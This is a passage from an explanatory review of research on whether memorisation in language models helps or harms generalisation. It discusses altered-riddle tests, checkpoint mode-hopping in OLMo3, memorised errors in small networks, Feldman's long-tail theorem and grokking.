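The clearest recent test on familiar questions uses riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the new version needs no trick. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave every item ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended reasoning. A hundred adults each answered six of the items.

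The models averaged 85% on the genuine riddles and 51% on the altered ones, while the people scored 51% and 81% respectively. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 91% came from looking for a trick. This figure only approximates the share of errors that repeat the familiar answer, because a model might invent a new trick instead. The models did respond to the change, using a trick in 83% of their answers to the genuine riddles and 50% of their answers to the altered ones.

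All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. Gemini averaged 91% across both kinds of riddle, so it must have scored at least about 82% on the altered ones, which is about as well as the people did. The other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of their answers to altered riddles.

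Models from early 2026 still showed the effect, though one had largely overcome it on these riddles. The effect had already shrunk for milder changes. In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues rewrote MATH problems with new numbers, and models lost between 58% and 80% of their original score. About a year later, Huang and colleagues tested other models with simple changes, and most lost only a few points. The riddle and chess studies kept the 2026 models' reasoning to a minimum, so they may overstate how often people see recitation when a model can reason for longer. However, RoR-Bench gives no reason to assume that extra reasoning always helps.

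*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on human-written puzzles. Of the 75 riddles in the set that all the models completed, 72 were solved by at least one model. Most of the puzzles that no model solved hid information in the way the text was presented, or involved ciphers, cryptic clues or mathematics. Because the puzzles were unaltered, the scores do not show whether the models worked out the riddles they solved or remembered them.

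Performance on unfamiliar tasks has also improved quickly. Pleiss and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, where the best models scored below 1% at its release in March 2026. By September the ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions. These environments have no well-known answer to recite, so the rise does not show whether a riddle with the trick removed would fool Astra.

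### Other explanations for the falls

A model may treat "drifting" as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant to ask, which would often be helpful in ordinary use. To try to rule this out, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no errors and instructed them to follow the literal wording. On the altered problems, o1's score rose from 30% to 41% and GPT-4.5's from 27% to 37%, but the average gap between scores on the original and altered problems narrowed only from 52 points to 47. Treating the changes as typing errors therefore explains some of the failures, and somewhat more of them in the better models.

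The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 82% to 44%, because the model became pedantic. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it objected that "fair" was undefined. Training a model to take every odd condition literally might make it worse at understanding people who write carelessly.

Some of the altered problems have no solution, such as finding an odd ball with a balance that does not weigh accurately. Models nearly always invented a solution. o1 got 14% of these problems right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3%. But only 32 of the 158 text problems were unsolvable, and leaving them out would raise o1's overall score on altered problems only from 30% to 34%. GPT-4.5's score on the unsolvable problems rose from 13% to 58% when the prompt included both the warning about literal wording and one worked example of an unsolvable problem. It seems to have failed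 earlier more because it did not expect unsolvable problems than because it could not recognise them.

Ambiguous wording is harder to rule out as an explanation, especially in translation. GPT-4.5 pointed out that two cars "traveling in the opposite directions" in the English version might be heading towards each other, one going east and the other west. In the Chinese version they drive back to back, so they are clearly moving apart. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), which reused the 158 text problems to test later models such as OpenAI's o3, nevertheless describes them as concise and unambiguous. A few of the altered riddles also allow a sensible trick answer. Fascendini and colleagues accepted such answers as correct, but the models still averaged only 51%.

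People also find unfamiliar rules harder. Someone who has added in base 10 since childhood will make mistakes in base 9, and nobody concludes that they cannot add. This is a good argument against inferring from the counterfactual tasks that models have no general skill. It applies to the chess results too, since Pleiss and colleagues had no human players to compare with. But difficulty cannot explain why the models found the altered riddles harder, because people found them much easier. The comparison is not quite even, since the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while most of the riddles may have appeared many times in the models' training data. However, the experiment was meant to expose that difference in familiarity.

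The models' partial success under changed rules counts against the strongest reading of premise 2, that they can only repeat what they have stored. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence against it in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages to the models, with rules that run against the patterns of ordinary text, and gave no examples. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some outputs matched the translation key exactly. The models included GPT-4o and a Llama base model, so the ability is not confined to the newest systems.

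Karpathy claimed only that models *sometimes* rely on memory too much. A model can have a general ability and still fail to use it, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. Ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random; the chance that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve the altered problem, but did so in only half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as if it were the original one.

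### Do models that memorised more recite more?

If memorisation causes recitation, the models that have memorised most should recite most, but comparisons across models give mixed results. On RoR-Bench's text problems, models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered versions (a correlation of about 0.72). But on its 57 pairs of image problems, many of them based on famous optical illusions, the three models with the highest scores on the originals had the three lowest on the altered versions. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91% to 18%. Yan and colleagues found that these three models, all from OpenAI, were much more likely to name the well-known illusion in their answers, and a model that has named one may stop examining the picture.

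Neither comparison measures memorisation directly, and the models also differ in many other ways. A larger model may store more riddles and also reason better, so one effect can offset or hide the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a single model at different stages of training, using tasks such as reversed labels or puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, or by training otherwise similar models to memorise different amounts.

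Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and tested whether it reproduced the rest verbatim. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. Across individual riddles, stronger memorisation was associated with better performance on the original but worse performance on the altered version. Each additional unit on their memorisation scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer to the altered riddle by 0.76, which would lower a model's accuracy from 50% to about 43%.

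This result fits premise 2 better than the earlier ones because it links the failure to memorisation of the particular riddle. It is still a correlation, though. The riddles that models have memorised are the famous ones, which may also have more striking tricks, or wording that is harder to alter without still suggesting the original answer. The effect is also modest compared with the 34-point gap between genuine and altered riddles.

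The mathematics results suggest the opposite. MATH has a training part, which developers can use to train models, and a test part. Huang and colleagues drew problems from both. Familiarity clearly helped MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, which solved 32% of the original problems from the training part and 5% of those from the test part. On the simple versions, it solved 7% and 8% respectively, so the advantage disappeared once the problems changed.

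If memorising a problem made a model more likely to recite, models should have done worse on the hard versions of training problems than on those of test problems. MetaMath did, but only slightly, scoring 5% against 7%, and 12 of the 18 models did better on the hard versions of training problems. The comparison is rough, because the two groups contain only 164 and 115 problems and may not be equally difficult, and some models may also have trained on the public test problems. But it gives no sign that having seen the original problem generally made models worse on the hard version.

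The difference may arise because a riddle teaches little beyond its answer, while a worked mathematics problem also teaches a method. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the hard version. o1-mini then solved 24 problems it had previously failed, and failed 24 it had previously solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt, but the researchers also tried a randomly chosen example from the same branch of mathematics in place of the original. Fourteen of the 15 models in that comparison did better on the hard versions with the original.

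The familiar solution evidently misled the models on some problems, but they did better overall with it in the prompt. A solution in the prompt differs slightly from one stored in the parameters, since the model can reread it and compare it with the new question line by line.

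## How stored and general computations compete inside one model

Premise 3 is that stored patterns compete with general mechanisms inside a model, and sometimes determine the output when the general mechanism would have given the right answer. Wrong answers alone cannot establish this, because the model may never have had a working general mechanism. Researchers have looked for better evidence inside networks, where they sometimes find two answers to the same question. They have also tested copies of one model saved at different points in its training to see whether it keeps using an ability it already has.

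### Two answers in one network

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each component of a layer adds its output to a running total, and at the end the network turns that total into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Different components can therefore raise the scores of different answers. The answer with the higher final score is more probable, and no part of the network has to select a method beforehand.

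Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced this competition in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could complete this with "Apple", a fact stored during training, or "Google", copied from the prompt. Across 10,000 such prompts, the copied answer beat the stored fact 96% of the time.

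Attention heads in the later layers had the most influence on the outcome. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and several of the later heads carried "Google" forward. Two others favoured "Apple", mainly by lowering the score of "Google". When the researchers multiplied the weight these two heads gave to the word "Google" by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%.

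Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* but found that they depended heavily on the prompt. Rewriting the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised GPT-2's factual answers from 5% to 50% without changing the network. The two heads had the most effect on products whose names contain the answer, such as the Honda Aviator. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

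One network can therefore hold both answers, and the wording of the input helps determine which one it gives. But this only weakly supports premise 3, because the model usually copied from the prompt instead of giving the stored fact. Copying from the prompt is not memorisation of training data, nor is it really a general method for working out who developed the iPhone.

### Reversed labels

Another kind of experiment tests whether a model follows an association learned in training or a rule it has to infer from the prompt. The prompt contains film reviews with their labels reversed, so that favourable reviews are marked negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. If the new review is favourable, a model that has inferred the rule will label it negative, while one that follows the learned association will label it positive.

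*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports this experiment on several families of models, with 16 examples of each label in every prompt. Scores measured agreement with the ordinary labels, so a score well below 50% meant that a model had followed the reversed ones. The score of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the example labels were reversed. Small models' scores barely changed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched the reversed labels about 52% of the time, roughly the same as guessing.

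Later training can also change the outcome. Google's PaLM followed reversed labels well enough to bring its score down to 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions followed them no better than chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning such models on tasks with arbitrary labels. This restored the ability even though the extra training included no reversed labels, which suggests that instruction tuning had overridden the ability rather than erased it.

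Calling a favourable review positive does not depend on memorising particular reviews, and it works well on new ones. It is a general rule that the model applies where it does not fit.

### Sudden changes during pre-training

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tracked how stored and general computations compete during the training of large models. They used OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers have published the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They wrote six tests in which following a shallow pattern gives a different answer from doing the task itself.

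| Test | Example | Shallow answer | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | Reviews with reversed labels, then "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations whose answer is always 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth against plausibility | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
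| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more; what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | None defined | The doctor's name |

In the reversed-label test, a prompt might pair "a great movie" with Negative and "terrible film" with Positive, followed by dozens more examples. To label "a smile on your face" correctly, the model must recognise that the phrase is favourable, infer from the examples that favourable reviews are labelled Negative, and answer Negative. The general route therefore uses the same recognition of sentiment as the habit, and adds a step.

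In the "answer plus one" test, by contrast, the examples fit both arithmetic and counting up from 1. A shortened version of the prompt contains 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. For the next sum, 68 − 60, arithmetic gives 8 but counting gives 4. The full test has 32 worked sums before the question, so counting would give 33.

OLMo3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such sudden changes mode-hopping. Each interval added only about 1% to the model's training, and the model's scores on ordinary mathematical word problems stayed steady. The model could therefore probably subtract at all three checkpoints, but its answers at the middle one followed the counting pattern. It is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and then learned again.

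The other tests produced similar swings. From about 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3 32B could name Adolf Hitler from the list of facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints. Each historical figure had only five test questions, so changed answers to a few of them could produce a large swing.

Wen and colleagues also found swings when they fine-tuned the checkpoints. In one experiment, they trained a model on facts such as the distance from "city123" to Beijing, then asked it which city "city123" was. Whether it answered correctly depended on which checkpoint they started from.

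### Larger models give the general answer more often

OLMo3 7B relied on shallow patterns more than the 32B version did. One test showed words that all had the same number of r's, then asked how many r's are in "nontool", which has none. The 7B model scored close to zero on this test throughout pre-training. It also mostly gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The 32B model gave the general answer more often but had sudden lapses.

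A larger model uses more computation per training token. When Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of computation, the larger ones had no advantage. Their lead after training on equal numbers of tokens may therefore come as much from the extra computation as from size itself.

Either way, the result casts doubt on the hope that a small network will generalise better because it has less room for memories, since the small models here were more prone to shallow answers. The comparison does not refute Karpathy's proposal, which also involves much cleaner training data than these models had, but it suggests that reducing a model's capacity would not be enough.

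### Checks on the result

Wen and colleagues considered several other explanations for the swings. Scores on ten common datasets stayed steady, which is evidence against noise in the models' answers, because noise should have made those scores swing too. In a May 2026 version of the study, they report accuracies of 80% to 100% on the classification tasks when the labels were not reversed.

The difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers also swung, so the use of accuracy did not create the sudden effect. Accuracy alone could have given a false impression of suddenness. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% and the wrong one 51% scores zero on that question, and a shift of two points would make it correct. If many questions were this close, a tiny change in the model could change its accuracy a lot.

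The swings might also have come from optimisation itself, because training changes the parameters in steps that can overshoot and make performance jitter. The researchers gave a checkpoint one further step of training, and even an unusually large step barely changed its answers. They also averaged the parameters of five checkpoints, which should cancel out much of the jitter. This reduced the swings but did not remove them. A single step is a short test, since 20 billion tokens separate the checkpoints in the "answer plus one" example, but the two results together make simple jitter an unlikely explanation.

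Mode-hopping can vary by task, so a checkpoint could follow the shallow pattern on one task and the general rule on another. In the reversed-label test, results on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints. Between film reviews and questions sorted by topic, the correlation was close to zero. Results on reworded versions of the same reviews did rise and fall together. Wen and colleagues suggest that the long IMDB reviews contain more words such as "happy" and "sad", which make the model more likely to give the usual label. If so, the outcome depends on the strength of the cues in the input as well as on the state of training.

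### Choosing checkpoints and data

To see whether their tests predicted performance on harder work, Wen and colleagues compared two OLMo3 32B checkpoints, one with consistently high scores on the tests (after 4.5 trillion tokens) and one with low scores (after 4.9 trillion). They fine-tuned both on mathematics and then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. Safety training also held better in the earlier checkpoint.

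The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also generalised better than the nearby checkpoints Wen and colleagues sampled, and better than the final checkpoints from pre-training and the stage after it. More training had improved performance on familiar kinds of task but not this kind of transfer. The evidence is thin, because the researchers deliberately chose two extreme checkpoints and the result covers only supervised fine-tuning. They also tried reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning quickly became very short and the attempt failed.

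A small experiment on training data is more informative about causes. Wen and colleagues knew from the original training run which batches of text had been followed by more counting on the "answer plus one" test and which by more arithmetic. They took an intermediate checkpoint of the 32B model and continued its training on randomly chosen text, text associated with counting, or text associated with arithmetic. With randomly chosen text, the model kept swinging between the two behaviours. With either of the other selections, it settled on the behaviour associated with that text.

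This shows that the choice of text can influence which computation prevails, at least on this one test. It does not show what the helpful text had in common. The researchers used the same test to select the text and to judge the outcome, so the effect may not extend to other tasks. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

### The conjecture about capacity

Wen and colleagues explain mode-hopping as competition for limited capacity. Models learn shallow computations early in training, and the general ones that develop later compete with them for the same parameters. On this view, the text in each stretch of training determines which computations prevail. The researchers link the idea to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which examines abrupt changes in what models learn as their size and mix of training data vary.

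The data experiment supports the claim about text, but no experiment in the study tests the claim about capacity. Nobody measured how much of the networks' capacity was in use, or freed some of it to see whether the swings stopped. The advantage of larger models fits the conjecture, but the extra computation they received could also explain it. In May, Wen and colleagues described the two modes as different algorithms carried out by distinct circuits (sets of connected components). In the later version they call the modes different computations, but they still explain the swings by competition between general and shallow circuits. That explanation is also a conjecture, because their tests measure behaviour and cannot show whether separate circuits exist.

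The researchers also tried to predict which checkpoints would generalise well from the complexity of their internal activity, on the common assumption that simple solutions generalise better. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers would have reached about 0.4 because the researchers reported the best layer for each measure. Some checkpoints that generalised well had simple internal activity by these measures, and others had complex internal activity. A developer therefore cannot assume that making a network simpler will make it more general.

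These results also differ from premise 3 because much of the shallow behaviour is not memorisation. In the repeated-answer and successive-answer tests, the misleading pattern is in the prompt, so a model could copy "83" without having stored any training passage. The intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem comes from subtracting one price from the other, and the researchers used 200 versions with different details, so the models could not just recite a well-known answer. Common misconceptions are closer to stored content, because a model may have read them many times.

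The hidden-identity test requires memorisation as well as reasoning. The model has to connect the clues, but however well it reasoned, it would fail if it had not stored details such as the name of Hitler's doctor.

### Memorised errors that reuse correct calculation

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation in *Reason to Rote* by training small networks on data with deliberate errors. One network learned four-digit addition from 40,000 sums, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit in each wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the network could fit these examples only by memorising them.

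The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. Early in training, it gave the correct answer even to sums it had seen only with a wrong one. By the end, it reproduced those wrong answers almost perfectly while still solving new sums.

Du and colleagues then looked for the correct answers inside the trained network. They converted the running total after each layer into token scores, as if the network had stopped there. They concentrated on the first digit because it largely determined whether the rest of the answer would be right. After an intermediate layer, this method gave the correct first digit for about half of the sums with memorised errors, and the memorised digit for about 10%. By the final layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The network had evidently computed at least part of the right answer before it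 gave the wrong one.

In a second task, memorisation reused an intermediate result of the general method. The network learned that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and had to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To reason its way to the correct answer, the network must first identify Drew. It could have memorised a wrong answer without this step, by attaching the answer directly to the question. But when Du and colleagues removed the information about the person in the middle, the network also became worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, though the damage to correct reasoning was greater.

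In the addition network, the researchers traced memorisation to small changes in individual neurons. One neuron normally responded strongly when a sum came to between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The network had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, but the correct answer is 7564. The neuron kept its general pattern, but its response to this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics.

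This overlap casts doubt on premise 5, that developers can reduce memorisation without loss of general ability. If recall and reasoning use the same components, cutting those components could damage both. But when Du and colleagues replaced the neurons' responses with those from before the network had memorised the errors, recall of the errors fell sharply and performance on new sums hardly suffered. This method required a copy of the network that could already add but had not yet memorised the errors. The developer of a large language model would probably have no such copy, since the model learns facts and skills together.

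The experiment's networks were also tiny compared with commercial models, and they did not write out their reasoning. But Du and colleagues found the same sequence in a network of half a billion parameters, with the correct answer in earlier layers and the memorised one later. They also acknowledge that generalisation would eventually collapse if enough training answers were wrong.

### What premise 3 gains and lacks

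The addition network gives Premise 3 considerable support, because a stored answer displaced a correct one that the network had at least partly computed. But this happened only on sums the network had memorised. On new sums the general method prevailed, so the memories did no harm where Karpathy argues they should. In OLMo3 the shallow computation did prevail on new questions, but it mostly relied on a habit or a pattern in the prompt rather than a memory of particular training examples. The premise still lacks a demonstration that a memorised example can override a working general method on an unfamiliar input.

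Altered riddles are the most likely place to find a stored answer overriding a correct general computation, because models do worse on a changed riddle when they remember the original well. In the addition network, each error was tied to one exact sum, but a model may have learned to give a famous riddle's answer to anything that resembles the riddle. To find out, researchers would have to look inside a model for the correct answer to an altered riddle that it gets wrong.

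The speed of mode-hopping also counts against the idea that the amount of stored material matters most. Wen and colleagues did not measure memorisation at the three checkpoints around 2.19 trillion tokens, but a model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens is unlikely to have gained and then lost a large share of its memorised material over the next 40 billion. If that material stayed roughly the same while the score went from 81% to zero and back, developers might gain more from influencing which computation prevails, by choosing the training data or steering the finished model, than from deleting memorised material. Testing successive checkpoints on altered riddles, and on recall of the originals, would help to show whether recitation can also change sharply while the amount of memorised material stays about the same.

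## Whether memorising helps or harms generalisation

A network can contain both memorised answers and a general method. Du and colleagues found that memorising a few wrong sums did not stop a network from adding correctly. There are still serious arguments for and against the idea that networks would learn better general methods if they memorised less.

Memorising may harm generalisation for two reasons. First, a network has a limited number of parameters, and those that store particular examples are less available for general mechanisms. Second, training changes parameters mainly to correct poor predictions. Once a network gives a memorised answer a probability of 0.99, its loss on that example is only about 0.01, so further training on that example does little to teach it the rule behind the answer.

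The argument that memorising helps generalisation is that many of the cases a model will face are of rare kinds, which rules learned from common cases do not cover. A stored example may be the only information the model has about such a kind, so a model that failed to store it would make more mistakes.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made a mathematical argument that memorising helps generalisation. He considered classifiers, programs that assign a label to each input. He counted a label as memorised in the counterfactual sense, when the classifier would probably get it wrong if it hadn't trained on that example.

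Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, includes many species in many settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so their frequencies have a long tail. Many subpopulations will therefore appear exactly once in a training set. If the classifier cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it can fit the example only by memorising it.

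When only one training example comes from a subpopulation, the value of memorising its label depends on how rare the subpopulation is. If it accounts for about one case in n, where n is the number of training examples, other members will probably turn up later, and the memorised label will help classify them. If it is far rarer, the label is almost useless. A single example doesn't show how rare its subpopulation is, so a classifier can keep all the useful labels only by keeping the useless ones too.

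Suppose a classifier sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its 1,000 training photographs include one each of 100 rare species. If each of these species makes up 0.1% of the mushrooms it will face, together they make up 10%. Failing to fit those photographs therefore puts up to 10 percentage points of accuracy at risk, although guessing would get about half of these mushrooms right. Suppose the training set also includes single photographs of 20 oddities, each of which makes up one in a million mushrooms. Memorising the oddities would gain at most 0.002 points, but ignoring every species with a single photograph to avoid storing them would risk the full 10.

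Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each single example that the classifier does not fit:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples that the classifier gets wrong

Here τ is the average share of future cases that belong to a subpopulation, given that it appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible classifier has an error rate of about 15%, and one that fits none of these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

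The argument that memorising helps generalisation even applies to some wrong labels. If nothing else in the data shows the right label, the given one is usually still the best guess. If the data includes many similar examples, they show the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, notes that a mislabelled example and a useful rare one are statistically indistinguishable during training. Memorising labels may therefore make a model worse when a large share of them are wrong, as another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions.

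As evidence, Feldman cites results from training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. These methods lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. They also add random noise during training, so memorisation was not the only thing that changed. According to the 2025 survey, later experiments on images and on language tasks supported the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first to test the theory on language.

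The theorem assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data and that all members of a subpopulation share a label. Recitation occurs where the second assumption fails. An altered riddle, for example, looks like another instance of the famous one but has a different answer. Storing an example can therefore help a model with ordinary rare cases but cause errors on altered ones, and Feldman's argument does not establish which effect is larger when the input distribution shifts.

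### New combinations of memorised parts

Memorisation can help a model handle new combinations of rare features, at least in simple models. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied linear models, which add up the effects of several features, most of them rare. Suppose one training example shows that a certain feature adds 3 to the answer, and another shows that a different feature adds 5. A model that has memorised both examples can predict that the two features together add 8, even if they never appear together in training. Zhou and colleagues prove that a model fitted to all its training data can handle such combinations, even when each rare feature appeared only once. Its error then depends on how many rare features the new input combines and how noisy the training answers were.

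They found the same effect in small image networks that had to predict the total for three pictures, some of which showed characters that appeared exactly once in the training data. Networks that had memorised the training data gave correct totals for new inputs with two such characters. Networks trained with heavy weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that kept them from memorising, did much worse. So did networks that processed the three pictures as one image, which suggests that a network must be able to treat the parts separately as well as memorise.

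Heavy weight decay restricts everything a network learns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation. The shift also favours generalisation because every part keeps its old meaning in the new combination, whereas in an altered puzzle the new condition changes what the familiar parts imply.

### Facts that a model learns by rote

Language models can also use memorised facts in new ways. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as "mother". They trained models to repeat the facts with a meaningless token in place of the relation, so that "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" became something like "Gene Finley blick Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on some of the same facts in plain English, and tested them on the remaining facts and on new wordings.

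The more often a model repeated the facts before fine-tuning, the better it answered questions afterwards. After three passes through a set of facts about authors, it recalled 48% of them in their original form, and after fine-tuning it answered 35% of newly worded questions. With six passes it recalled all the facts and answered 89% of the questions. With ten passes it answered 98%, so extra repetition helped even after recall was perfect. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a single fact, it still answered about 75%.

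The approach worked on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned the relations in English could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. These languages were rare or absent in the fine-tuning data but familiar from pre-training.

In this study, the model's access to the facts generalised. Nobody can work out who an invented person's mother is, so the model had to store every answer, and a model that memorised less would have had fewer facts to draw on. The result therefore shows that a memorised fact need not be tied to one wording, but not that memorising improves reasoning.

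The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Wu and colleagues taught a model that A is the mother of B and that B studied at C, then asked where A's child studied. Accuracy was 14% with no rote learning and after 5, 10 and 15 passes, then rose to 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version, it rose only from 8% to 16%. The model reasoned much better with facts in the prompt than with stored facts. It scored 95% with both facts in the prompt. When asked for a relation in reverse, it reached 26% from stored facts and 100% with the fact in the prompt.

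### Logic puzzles

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied puzzles that a model could in principle solve without storing any answers. The puzzles are about knights and knaves. Knights always tell the truth, and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would make Bob a knave. Bob must therefore be a knave, so Ann's statement is true and she is a knight.

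The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. To estimate memorisation, they made a small change to each training puzzle and computed:

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) ÷ all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after they are changed, its score is 0.5, roughly the result reported for puzzles with eight people. Like the rewording tests on code models, the score measures how often a model fails a problem it had solved once the problem is changed. Such failures may reflect poor understanding as well as memorisation.

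As training continued, the memorisation score and accuracy on new puzzles both rose. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles that came with answers but no working, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none.

Part of the joint rise comes from how the memorisation score is calculated. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 training puzzles early on, but fails 16 of those 20 when they are changed. Its score is 16 out of 100, or 0.16. Later it solves 90 and fails 45 of them when they are changed, so its score is 0.45. The score has nearly tripled, but the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change has fallen from 80% to 50%. In the models Xie and colleagues tested, this share also fell as the memorisation score rose.

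Heavy memorisation and better reasoning can develop together, but the result doesn't show that one caused the other. The researchers varied the amount of training, which could have produced both. In another experiment, they trained Llama on puzzles whose answers all contained at least one mistake, and its accuracy on new puzzles still improved. It must have learned something beyond the answers, perhaps from the people whose roles were still given correctly. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but did when no more than half were.

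When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, the fine-tuned models got almost every puzzle wrong. Random guessing would solve one three-person puzzle in eight, so the error looks systematic. They suggest that the models kept treating knights as honest. The same training had improved performance on larger and smaller puzzles, which also differed from the training data but kept the original meaning of "knight".

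### Grokking and the order of learning

Grokking is a delayed shift from fitting the training examples to following a general rule. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on small sets of algorithmic problems. In a typical case, a network trained on part of a modular addition table soon answers every training sum correctly but does poorly on the rest of the table. If training continues long after this point, its accuracy on the other sums eventually rises sharply.

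Networks can also generalise before they memorise. The addition network of Du and colleagues learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. The data made this order likely, because addition explained nearly all the examples and the network could fit the rest only by memorising them. In modular addition with no errors, memorising and following the rule fit the training sums equally well, so a network may do whichever it learns faster. Song and Ye give the same explanation for why only their larger networks consistently memorised first. Wu and colleagues summarise a similar account from 2024, which explains grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits whose outcome depends on the sizes of the model and its training set.

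Grokking weakens the second premise of the argument for harm. A network that has already memorised its training set can still learn the rule, so a low loss does not remove all pressure to learn it. To show that memorising is a useful first step, researchers would still have to find that a network prevented from memorising learns the rule later or not at all. Tests of grokking also use held-out entries from the same table as the training data, so they do not show whether a rule learned late is more robust to shifted inputs than one learned early.

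### Repeated text and damage to copying

Repeating training data clearly harmed models in early experiments at Anthropic. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small, repeated subset. They varied the size of the subset, and so the number of repetitions, while keeping its share of training at 10%. Every run therefore had the same amount of unique text, so a shortage of it cannot explain why some runs did much worse than others.

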